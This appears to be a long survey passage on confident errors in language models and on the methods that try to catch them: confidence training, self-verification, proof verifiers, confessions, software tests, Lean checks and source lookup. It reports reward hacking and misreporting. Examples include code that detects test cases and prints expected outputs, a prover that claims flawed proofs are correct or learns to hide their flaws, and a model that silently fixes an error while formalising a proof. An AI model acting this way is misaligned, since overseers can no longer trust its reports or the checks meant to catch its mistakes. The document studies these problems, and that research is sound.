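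Kadavath and colleagues recognised that their model might have learned how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what it knows itself. To separate the two, they trained two 12-billion-parameter models that had been pretrained on different text, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.41 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.48 on its own questions and 0.41 on A's. Each model had some knowledge of its own strengths, but gaps of 0.05 and 0.07 are small for questions chosen because one model knew the answer and the other didn't. General difficulty probably accounts for much of P(IK).

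The estimate also changed with material in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when the researchers added an encyclopaedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had not included such articles. Good hints for mathematics problems also raised the estimate. Hints that led to a wrong answer raised it too, but by less.

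Some failures of self-recognition are just mismatches between a model's replies about whether it knows something and the answers it can give. In one example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly answered "lignite" when asked directly for a brown, fibrous type of coal, but replied that it didn't know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the question. In another, the model replied that it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when first asked whether it knew. Training made the two replies consistent in both examples. That consistency is useful, but it doesn't rule out confident mistakes, because a model can reply that it knows the answer and then firmly give a wrong one.

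### Learning from graded answers

A model has more information to judge by when it sees a finished answer. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) collected answers by LLaMA 2 and Mistral models to about 20,000 questions, had each answer marked right or wrong, and trained the models to predict the mark. A probe on the unchanged models' activations did poorly on open-ended questions. Training a small set of weights added to the network worked much better. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the methods that need no training, and worked almost as well as the full 20,000. Averaged over six models, calibration error was 0.11 and AUROC was 0.72.

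Kapoor and colleagues then tested whether the models had only learned how often they get each kind of question wrong, without assessing the particular answer. They replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original marks. A model trained on this data can learn which kinds of question tend to go with which mark, but not what a right answer looks like. It did surprisingly well, about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than the model trained on the real answers. So a good part of the learned confidence came from error rates by topic, and the rest from how well the answer fitted the question.

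Very little of what this training taught seemed to be self-knowledge. Mistral 7B predicted which of LLaMA 2 7B's answers were right better than LLaMA 2 7B did. Kadavath and colleagues did find that a model had a small advantage in predicting its own success, but it made those predictions before any answer existed. At that stage, an outside model can anticipate the answering model's mistakes only by knowing its habits. Once the answer is written, a model with more knowledge can judge it, whichever model wrote it.

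In a preliminary study with 181 participants, Kapoor and colleagues showed people a model's answers to exam questions along with a confidence score. Participants tended to accept high-confidence answers and reject low-confidence ones when the scores were trained, but mostly ignored the scores when they were random. A high trained score on a firm mistake may therefore make users more likely to accept it than if they had seen no score.

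### Two signals in one number

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, looked directly at what happens to confident mistakes. They trained ten open models from Alibaba, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, without reasoning. The five question sets were general exam questions with four or ten options, computer-generated arithmetic with four or ten options, and medical questions with four options.

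They split each set by topic, so the test questions came from topics missing from the training data. They held out philosophy, history and computer science from the general exam, and ophthalmology, physiology and skin from the medical questions. For arithmetic, they held out multiplication by a one-digit number, which is close to topics they kept for training, such as multiplication by a two-digit number and addition of a one-digit number.

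Multiple choice has the advantage that researchers can read a model's full answer distribution in one step, with no sampling. Yax and colleagues defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. They defined output consistency as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. It is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option. Three invented cases with four options show how the two measures come apart.

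| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on the right option, 0.01 on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 on every option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.97 on one wrong option, 0.01 on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The researchers trained each model to minimise the squared gap between its confidence and its accuracy, using added weights and a probe at the end of the network. Five runs for each combination of model and question set produced 250 trained versions. These versions could no longer answer questions, so their confidence always refers to the original model's answers.

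Before training, the percentages the models stated were almost unrelated to their accuracy on the test topics, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and every model improved on every set. Part of the increase may come from using a probe to read the model's confidence after training, instead of the percentage it stated. Activations can contain a better estimate than the stated percentage, so a probe on the untrained network would have been a fairer baseline.

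Plotting confidence against accuracy for each question shows a pattern that is not visible in the average. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, the plot is U-shaped. Confidence is rightly high on questions where the model gives nearly all its probability to the correct option, and lower where accuracy is moderate. It rises again on many questions where accuracy is close to zero. These are the confident errors, where the model reliably picks the same wrong option and predicts that it will be right.

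The same confidence values correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence also never fell below 25%, the expected score for guessing among four options, although accuracy was lower than that on many questions. To predict worse-than-chance accuracy, the model would need evidence against its own favourite option.

A model with no such evidence would minimise its training loss this way. Suppose it puts 0.97 on one option for each of 1,000 questions, as in the table, and that option is right for 800 of them. If nothing distinguishes the other 200, the squared gap is smallest when the model reports its average accuracy, 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.78, for all 1,000. This confidence is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, but the model also reports 78% for each of the 200 confident errors.

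On arithmetic the pattern reversed. The same model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, so it gave low confidence even to wrong answers that it repeated consistently. Averaged over the ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher than the correlation with consistency on arithmetic, and 0.12 lower on the general and medical questions.

Yax and colleagues suspected that this depended on how close the test questions were to the training questions, not on arithmetic itself. They tested each trained model on all five sets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on general and medical ones. When models were trained on general or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency on every set, including arithmetic. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence came closer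 to consistency as questions got further in meaning from the nearest training questions. The correlation is moderate, at 0.49, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation.

The order of learning fits the same account. Confidence began to track consistency early in training. Later, on the general and medical sets, it tracked accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still tracked consistency on the held-out topics. A developer who tested such a model on questions resembling its training data would therefore get an excellent result that didn't apply to new subjects.

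The probe sat at the end of the network, where the model computes its option probabilities, which may have made consistency easy to read off. Yax and colleagues repeated everything with the probe halfway through. The correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but consistency kept its lead on the general and medical questions. Accuracy's advantage on arithmetic nearly disappeared, shrinking from 0.27 to 0.02. Consistency is therefore available well before the final layers, while the record of past performance seems to depend on later ones.

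Yax and colleagues call following consistency first-person self-knowledge, because the model uses information about its own state. They describe following accuracy as third-person, since the model learns its track record on certain topics much as an outside observer could. This track record resembles the record of a friend's language mistakes in the study by Kapoor and colleagues. It can expose a confident error, but only on topics where someone has already graded many of the model's answers.

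### Could firm errors be invisible from inside?

Why should consistency be the signal that carries over to new subjects? Yax and colleagues give an argument that would apply well beyond their ten models:

1. A model has no direct access to the truth. It has only its own beliefs.
2. Models learn from text that contains falsehoods. A model can therefore be just as sure of something false as of something true, and the two may look identical inside the network.
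3. The best available estimate of whether an answer is right is then how consistent it is with the model's beliefs.
4. Errors made with high consistency may therefore be undetectable from inside.

It is hard to dispute that a model answering from memory has access only to its own beliefs, but those beliefs give it more to go on than how strongly it holds any one of them. For example, a model that strongly favours Sydney as the capital of Australia may also have learned that the Australian parliament meets in Canberra. Putting the two together would reveal the mistake without outside help. Work by Kumaran and colleagues on Gemma suggests that models do evaluate finished answers in a partly separate way.

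That separate signal was no better than token probability at predicting whether the first answer was right, so it is weaker support than it looks. A second judgement from the same network can differ from the first and still depend on the same false information. Kadavath and colleagues raised a version of this concern in 2022, noting that a model trained to imitate human writing learns what people say, which their analysis could not distinguish from the truth.

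The claim that true and false beliefs can look the same inside the network is easier to test. If it held for every self-consistent error, a probe on the activations should do no better than chance at separating those errors from right answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues trained probes that did clearly better than chance on the self-consistent errors that semantic entropy missed. At least some of these errors can therefore be detected from the activations but not from the spread of sampled answers.

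This is limited evidence against the argument, for two reasons. First, token probabilities also did better than chance on those errors, so part of the trace is just that the model gave slightly lower probability to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Second, the probes read the activations after the model had written its answer, while Yax and colleagues asked for a prediction beforehand. Their models had all the options in the prompt but had not yet committed to one, which may rule out recognising an error from the question and answer together.

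Their measurements also can't show that the models had no information about firm errors, because they compare how closely confidence follows accuracy with how closely it follows consistency. Confidence could follow consistency more closely and still be a little lower on wrong answers than on equally consistent right ones. A more direct test would compute the AUROC of the trained confidence only on questions with high consistency, say above 0.95. A result near 0.5 on unfamiliar topics would be strong evidence for the conclusion, at least for these models and this kind of training.

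Yax and colleagues add an informal argument about capacity. If a system has $n$ bits of storage and uses $m$ of them for knowledge, it would have to fit a full account of its own limits into the remaining $n - m$ bits, and that account would have to cover all $n$ bits, including those that store the account. This is a reason to think that no system can know its limits completely, but it has little bearing on confident errors, because a model can flag a useful share of its mistakes without a complete account of itself.

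The experiments did not test larger models or reasoning, either of which might improve the results. They used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to 4-bit form. Larger models might transfer more, as they did for Kadavath and colleagues. Reasoning could let a model use its other beliefs, such as where the parliament meets. But it could also make matters worse, since Althoubi found that the errors that remain with reasoning on are repeated more often.

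The conclusion fairly describes what ordinary confidence training achieves, but on this evidence it is too strong to say that a model can detect none of its firm errors. On an unfamiliar topic, low confidence is a useful warning that the model might answer differently if asked again, while high confidence mostly means that it would give the same answer.

### Training a model to check finished work

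A model can learn to judge a complete solution instead of giving a number in advance. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models to do this for mathematics. At each step, the model writes eight solutions to every problem in a batch, and a program compares the results with the answer key. The researchers then show the model equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and reward it only for judging them correctly, not for solving problems.

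They compared these models with copies rewarded in the usual way for right answers. In the table, the verdicts are on solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the share of problems solved is averaged over six mathematics tests.

| Model size and training | Verdicts correct (%) | Problems solved (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, to solve | 46.0 | 20.2 | 1,604 |
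| 1.5B, to check | 62.3 | 21.7 | 1,227 |
| 3B, to solve | 55.2 | 28.5 | 3,273 |
| 3B, to check | 65.7 | 29.5 | 1,936 |
| 7B, to solve | 68.8 | 38.9 | 4,458 |
| 7B, to check | 69.5 | 38.4 | 1,152 |

The models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, with much shorter working. Chen and colleagues think the models trained to check recognise a likely mistake sooner and waste less text on checks that change nothing. Alternating between the two kinds of training beat either one alone for the smallest and largest models, which then solved 22.7% and 40.3% of problems. For the middle-sized model, alternating did about as well as training only to check (29.4%).

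The evidence that training to check improves checking is strongest for the smallest model. Before any training, the three models gave correct verdicts 45.6%, 59.8% and 64.5% of the time. Training the 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems improved its checking almost as much as training it to check, which weakens the claim that learning to solve doesn't help with checking. When the two kinds of training are compared on solving, training to solve sometimes brings only a small gain, so it is easy to beat. On one standard test, a majority vote over many of the smallest model's answers was right 52.2% of the time before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check.

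Chen and colleagues discarded every problem on which all eight solutions were wrong, because such problems are usually beyond the model and teach it little. For confident errors, this is the most important detail of their data preparation, because it removes every problem on which the model made the same mistake eight times. On each remaining problem, at least one of the eight solutions is right, so a model can often reach the correct verdict by solving the problem again and comparing results. On a self-consistent error, the same procedure would lead it to approve the mistake, and the training contained no examples that would have penalised this.

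The reported tests don't show whether the trained models catch such errors anyway. The percentages in the table don't separate wrong solutions accepted from right solutions rejected. They also come from judging another model's work, and Jin and colleagues found that models judge their own work more leniently. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the model trained to check recovered more often than the others. But inserted mistakes are easier to correct, as Tsui found, because the model can usually get those steps right itself.

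### When the verifier supplies the reward

Chen and colleagues could check every solution against an answer key, but a mathematical proof has no single final answer to look up. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to grade proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs written by a model, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier lists a proof's faults and scores it. Its reward is 1 minus the gap between its score and the mathematician's.

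Shao and colleagues saw that, given a flawed proof, the verifier could get this reward in full by giving the right score and inventing faults to justify it. They therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgement. The average quality of the verifier's fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. But the meta-verifier also assigned those quality scores, so the increase partly shows that training raised the quantity it was designed to raise.

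The proof-writing model then trained against the verifier. At first, when asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers responded by paying for honest self-assessment. If $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $s'$ the score that the model gives itself, the reward for a reply in the right format is

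$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m,$$

where $m$ is the meta-verifier's mark for the self-assessment. These are the rewards when $m$ is 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When the verifier has found a flaw, the model gets a reward of 0.24 for admitting it and 0 for denying it, so it no longer gains by falsely claiming success. But the formula doesn't include the expert's judgement. If the verifier missed a fatal flaw in a proof, the model gets 0.76 for reporting the flaw and 1 for calling the proof perfect. The reward therefore trains the model to predict the verifier's verdict, which is the same as being honest only when the verifier is right.

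The larger term, 0.76, creates a further problem because the model can raise $s$ either by writing better proofs or by writing flawed proofs whose flaws are harder to find. The second can happen without any intention to deceive, since training strengthens whatever happened to get a high score.

Suppose half of a model's proofs are right and the verifier accepts 95% of those. Of the flawed proofs, 90% have an obvious gap, which the verifier misses 5% of the time, and 10% have a flaw buried in a long calculation, which it misses 40% of the time. The verifier's false acceptance rate is then 8.5%, and about 92% of accepted proofs are right. If training changes the mix so that 80% of flawed proofs have the buried kind of flaw, the same verifier's false acceptance rate rises to 33%, and only 74% of accepted proofs are right. The share of all proofs accepted also rises, from 52% to 64%, so someone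 watching only the reward would think the model had improved. A false acceptance rate measured before training is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate afterwards.

Shao and colleagues keep improving the verifier as the proofs get harder to check. They run many independent analyses of each new proof and have the meta-verifier confirm any faults. If it confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof is labelled 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all human ones, and the researchers say that spot checks agreed well with expert judgement. Repeated analysis catches flaws that a single reading misses by chance. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof is labelled 1 and the next verifier learns to accept it. The proof writer and the verifier also start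 each round from the same network, so they are likely to miss the same flaws.

Marks from human experts are the best evidence on whether this happened. The experts judged that the finished model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For these results, the model wrote at least 64 proofs per problem, analysed each 64 times and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Choosing the highest-scoring proof from so many favours flawed proofs that the verifier wrongly scores highly, so it is impressive that the chosen proofs held up when experts marked them. On the problems it failed to solve fully, the model typically identified the real flaws in its proofs.

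Those results cover a few dozen competition problems. The researchers' comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because the verifier that graded the answers came from the same training process as the model that scored highest.

### Confessing a fault and not knowing of one

Some wrong answers involve a fault that the model could report. For example, a model that finds it can't write a program may instead write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results, leaving evidence of the shortcut in its own working. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025), OpenAI announced *confessions*, a method that trains models to report when they break instructions or take shortcuts like this. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel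 Wu and colleagues tried the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

After its answer, the model writes a second text, the confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. Joglekar, Chen, Wu and Barak, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where the caller can turn himself in, collect the reward and also keep the proceeds of the crime. If a shortcut earned 1 point and confessing to it lost the model that point, training would discourage confessing. When the confession has no effect on the reward for the answer, the model loses nothing by admitting the shortcut. The researchers hypothesise that this will teach models to confess as honestly as they can.

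Confident errors are different. If a model gives the wrong year for a treaty and everything in the network supports that year, the model has no shortcut to report. It could honestly confess "I am not aware of any mistake", and the year would still be wrong. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* lists hallucinations among the things the method gets models to report, but some hallucinations can be confident errors too. A model that invents a court case to fill a gap may have weak support for the name it chose, which a confession could reveal, but a model that learned a false date from its training text may have no such doubt.

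A developer could go further and mark "no mistake" as dishonest whenever the answer turns out to be wrong. But the model would then have to predict which of its answers are wrong, which is ordinary confidence training with a yes or no instead of a number. Unless it had better evidence than the models Yax and colleagues trained, it would learn to report a mistake on questions where its answers vary and "no mistake" on those it consistently gets wrong.

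A comment in a LessWrong discussion, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, points to a related difficulty for whoever grades the confessions. An admission is easy to check because it identifies the fault to look for, but a statement that everything is fine is as hard to verify as the original answer. The commenter accepts that the method can reveal faults a human would have missed, as long as models are bad at predicting which false statements will go undetected, but doubts that this will last as models improve.

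## Checking answers against tests, proofs and documents

A model can honestly report no mistake and still have made one, so evidence of a confident error often has to come from outside the model. An external verifier can check an answer by running a program, applying the rules of a proof checker, doing a calculation or consulting the text of a source. For example, an atlas lists Canberra as the capital of Australia, however strongly a model favours Sydney.

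### From claim to verdict

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model's code sorts the list and returns the middle element. A test runs the code on the list 3, 1, 2 and passes because the output matches the expected answer, 2. But the median of a list with an even number of entries is the average of the two central ones, and this code returns just one of them. Tests only cover the inputs that somebody thought to try, so the faulty code passes if no test uses a list with an even number of entries.

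A calculation can check a single step of a model's working. If the model writes

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x-1)(x+1)^2,$$

a program can substitute $x = 2$ on both sides. It gets 3 on the left and 9 on the right, so the equation is false (the correct factors are $(x-1)^2(x+1)$). This doesn't test whether the model should have been working on that polynomial at all. A model that misreads a sign in the question can do flawless algebra on the wrong problem.

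Trying more numbers can't prove that the polynomial is never negative for $x \geq -1$, because there are infinitely many, but a formal proof can. In Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, someone writes the claim as a formal statement and supplies a proof. A small program called the *kernel* accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results and the last step gives the statement. The kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, so it can't detect whether that statement differs from the intended claim.

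The usual way to check a historical claim, such as that two countries signed a treaty in 1912, is to look it up. A search engine finds a passage about the treaty, and a reader, often a language model, compares the dates. If the passage gives 1913, the reader rejects the answer. This check misses any error in the passage, and a language model may also misread the passage.

Many of these checks are only partly external. If a model writes both a median function and its tests, it may overlook lists of even length in both. The same risk arises when a model writes the formal statement for its own proof or chooses which documents to search for.

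### Coverage

Besides $s$ and $f$, the shares of right and wrong answers that a verifier accepts, a third number matters in practice. This is the verifier's *coverage*, the share of answers it can check at all. If a verifier covers a share $c$ of the wrong answers and the system lets unchecked answers through, the share of wrong answers that reach the user is

$$1 - c\,(1-f).$$

Suppose a verifier checks half of a model's wrong answers and accepts 5% of those it checks. If the system also releases unchecked answers, 52.5% of all the wrong answers get through. Rejecting every wrong answer the verifier checks would only lower that to 50%, while raising its coverage to 80% would lower it to 24%. The system could withhold unchecked answers instead, but it would lose the right answers among them.

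### Checking equations as the model writes them

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) applies the calculation check to a model's working while the model is still writing it. A program picks out each finished equation and splits chains such as $a = b = c$ into pairs. It skips definitions and equations whose two sides contain different symbols, since many of the latter are conditions to solve. It then substitutes numbers for the symbols in the remaining equations and compares the two sides. Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the model keeps writing while it runs.

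If the two sides differ, the system deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step and adds a correction phrased as the model's own thought. The correction begins "Wait, the line above is not correct" and gives the two values that should have matched. It doesn't give the right step, so the model has to work it out. The system intervenes at most three times per question.

Elimelech and colleagues tested three open models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts per problem in each condition.

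| Model | Right without checks (%) | Right with checks (%) | Answers with a failed equation (%) | Gain among those answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 62.4 | 68.0 | 53–55 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2 | 48.2 | 41–42 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.4 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 6.0 |

The checks removed 1.8% to 14.9% of wrong answers and increased the amount of text by 6% to 7%. Accuracy hardly changed on answers without a failed equation, which suggests the feedback caused the gains.

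When the models worked without interruption, the checker would have found a violation in 22% to 72% of their wrong answers, depending on the model. It misses errors in prose or in expressions it can't evaluate, as well as errors that involve no false equation. For example, a model that should integrate a function from 0 to 2 may copy the limits as 0 to 1 and then evaluate that integral correctly. Elimelech and colleagues note that misreadings, unsuitable strategies and correct calculations from a false premise can all pass their check.

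An answer with no failed equation is not much more likely to be right than the average answer. For Qwen3 4B, about 78% of answers had no failed equation. Even if all its right answers were in that group, only 30% of the group would be right, compared with 23% of all answers.

A failed equation is also only weak evidence that the final answer is wrong. For Qwen3 30B, the reported figures imply that at least four in ten right answers contained a failed equation. Models sometimes make a mistake and correct it later in the answer. The checker also ignores the problem's assumptions, so it could reject $\sqrt{x^2} = x$ by substituting a negative number even if the question says $x$ is positive. Discarding every flagged answer would therefore throw away many correct ones. Giving the model feedback loses fewer of them, because the model can reconsider the step and continue.

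Among the wrong answers with a violation, 21% to 51% came out right when the system intervened. That probably overstates the effect of the feedback, since a model that solves a problem only sometimes may succeed on its next attempt anyway. The gains of 6 to 10 points among flagged answers are a fairer measure.

Most of the improvement came on problems that a model solved inconsistently. For Qwen3 30B, about 82% of the gain came from problems it had solved one to three times in four attempts. Elimelech and colleagues found limited improvement on problems that a model had failed every time, although Gemma gained on some of them. Self-consistent errors can only occur on problems that a model fails every time, so this result is discouraging for reducing them. The evidence is indirect, though, because the study didn't record whether the failed attempts all gave the same wrong answer.

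### Tests with the wrong requirements

A software test depends on somebody's decision about what the software should do, whereas the question of whether two expressions are equal has a definite answer. OpenAI found out how hard that decision is when it audited two widely used programming benchmarks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, but not the tests, and its repair counts as right only if every test passes. Three engineers had reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

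For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the engineers only reviewed tasks that o3 had trouble with. But the roughly 82 faulty tasks they found make up about 16% of the benchmark on their own.

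In one task, a program that draws diagrams of Python code ignored the type labels that programmers attach to variables. The original repair introduced a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, but the task description never mentions it. A model can fix the program completely and still fail because it gave its function a different name. In another task, the tests cover three faults but the description mentions only one. Models often repaired that fault and failed on the other two.

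Faulty tests can also reward models for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A pass in this case is weaker evidence of programming skill than it appears.

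OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of all 731. A separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249, or 34.1%.

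Many of these faults cause tests to reject right answers, but some tests check too little and pass incomplete repairs, which makes confident errors look verified. For 9.4% of all tasks, the problem the engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

Overly strict tests are easier to find than lenient ones, because rejecting a good repair gives the developer a reason to investigate, while a bad repair that passes looks like any other success. The audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that o3 often failed, so it could not have found lenient tests on tasks that the model regularly passed.

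### Proofs with and without a formal check

Even a very reliable verifier can't catch errors in results it doesn't check. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a formal proof checker. OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors.

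A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an internal audit at OpenAI found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

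If errors were spread evenly over the main results, a perfect formal check with 42% coverage would leave 58% of them in place. The true share is probably higher, because an attempt to formalise a faulty proof is likely to fail, leaving the result unchecked. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority, which have no Lean proof. Coverage can be much lower in a particular field. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his work in number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

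### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A result proved in Lean can still differ from the one its reader has in mind. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum. The set must contain at least one point. A translation into Lean that omits this condition is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. This mistake is fairly safe, since Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement.

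A trivially true statement is more dangerous. The theorem requires a single point $x$ whose value is at least as high as the value at every other point $y$. If the translator swaps the order of the two conditions, the statement requires only that every $y$ has some $x$ whose value is at least as high, and choosing $x = y$ satisfies this. The swapped version holds even for $f(x) = x$ on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where the function has no maximum. Lean accepts the one-line proof, and anyone who sees only the theorem's name and a successful check will think the computer has proved the real theorem.

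In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* found some change of meaning in 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level analysis. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) found a higher failure rate for an AI agent that translated mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% were also judged faithful, so about a third of the well-formed translations failed on meaning. Some of these may have been acceptable, because two language models graded each translation and both had to give it at least 9 out of 10.

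Developers can instruct models to avoid the known tricks. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions that forbid a model translating proofs into Lean to weaken a condition, prove a lesser result or choose definitions that make the claim trivially true. If the original claim is too hard to prove, the model must leave a visible gap. These instructions help only if the model follows them, which Lean cannot check.

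Even when a theorem is translated correctly into Lean, a valid Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the polynomial from earlier, $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$, which is never negative for $x \geq -1$. They wrote a proof that wrongly factored it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the proof into Lean. The model silently corrected the factors and returned a valid Lean proof. Comparing the polynomial with the false factorisation at $x = 2$ would have exposed the mistake.

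This happens because the model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and no step compares the code with the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the kernel will accept the code only if it contains a different proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. One result in the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs $m+5$, which makes it weaker. For a later estimate involving pressure, the code proves a different bound by a different method. The researchers claim only that the Lean code doesn't show that the paper's argument is right, not that the paper is wrong.

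According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, while OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the main theorem still holds. But a mathematician who builds on the paper's $m+4$ bound would be relying on a result that this code doesn't establish.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This limit concerns the worst case, so an expert can still compare a particular theorem with its translation, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

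### Documents that mislead

A document check has the same weakness, because a reader may misunderstand a source's wording. In one case, reported in The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The website erdosproblems.com listed the problems as "open", but Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that this meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed.

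Checking the claim "these problems are unsolved" against the website would have seemed to confirm it. The papers that GPT-5 had found contradicted the claim, so searching for evidence against it would have worked better than searching for a matching sentence. A second source helps only if it has its own evidence, because even ten articles that copied the site's list would have repeated the same misunderstanding.

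Wang and colleagues (2026) studied unanimous answers to medical questions and found that searching for contrary evidence changed wrong answers more often than right ones. If a changed answer counts as rejected, passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only about 1.1 to 1.3.

The weak result may come from missing documents or from poor reading of good ones. The model that gave the original answer also wrote the search queries and read the documents, so the check used external evidence but still relied on the model's own judgement. Finding the right documents isn't enough by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol still seems to have made errors in Sánchez's test when it had only the relevant ones.

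### Trying again until something passes

If a verifier takes little compute to run, a system can keep generating answers until one passes. Even a model that is right one time in ten will eventually produce a right answer if it keeps trying, but the verifier may pass a wrong one first, so retrying doesn't necessarily turn a weak model into a strong one.

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt is right, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance that the verifier accepts an attempt is

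$$A = p\,s + (1-p)\,f.$$

For attempt $k$ to be the first accepted, the verifier must reject the previous $k-1$ attempts, which has probability $(1-A)^{k-1}$. Over at most $K$ attempts, the chance that the system returns a right answer is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (1-A)^{k-1}\,p\,s = \frac{p\,s}{A}\left[1-(1-A)^K\right].$$

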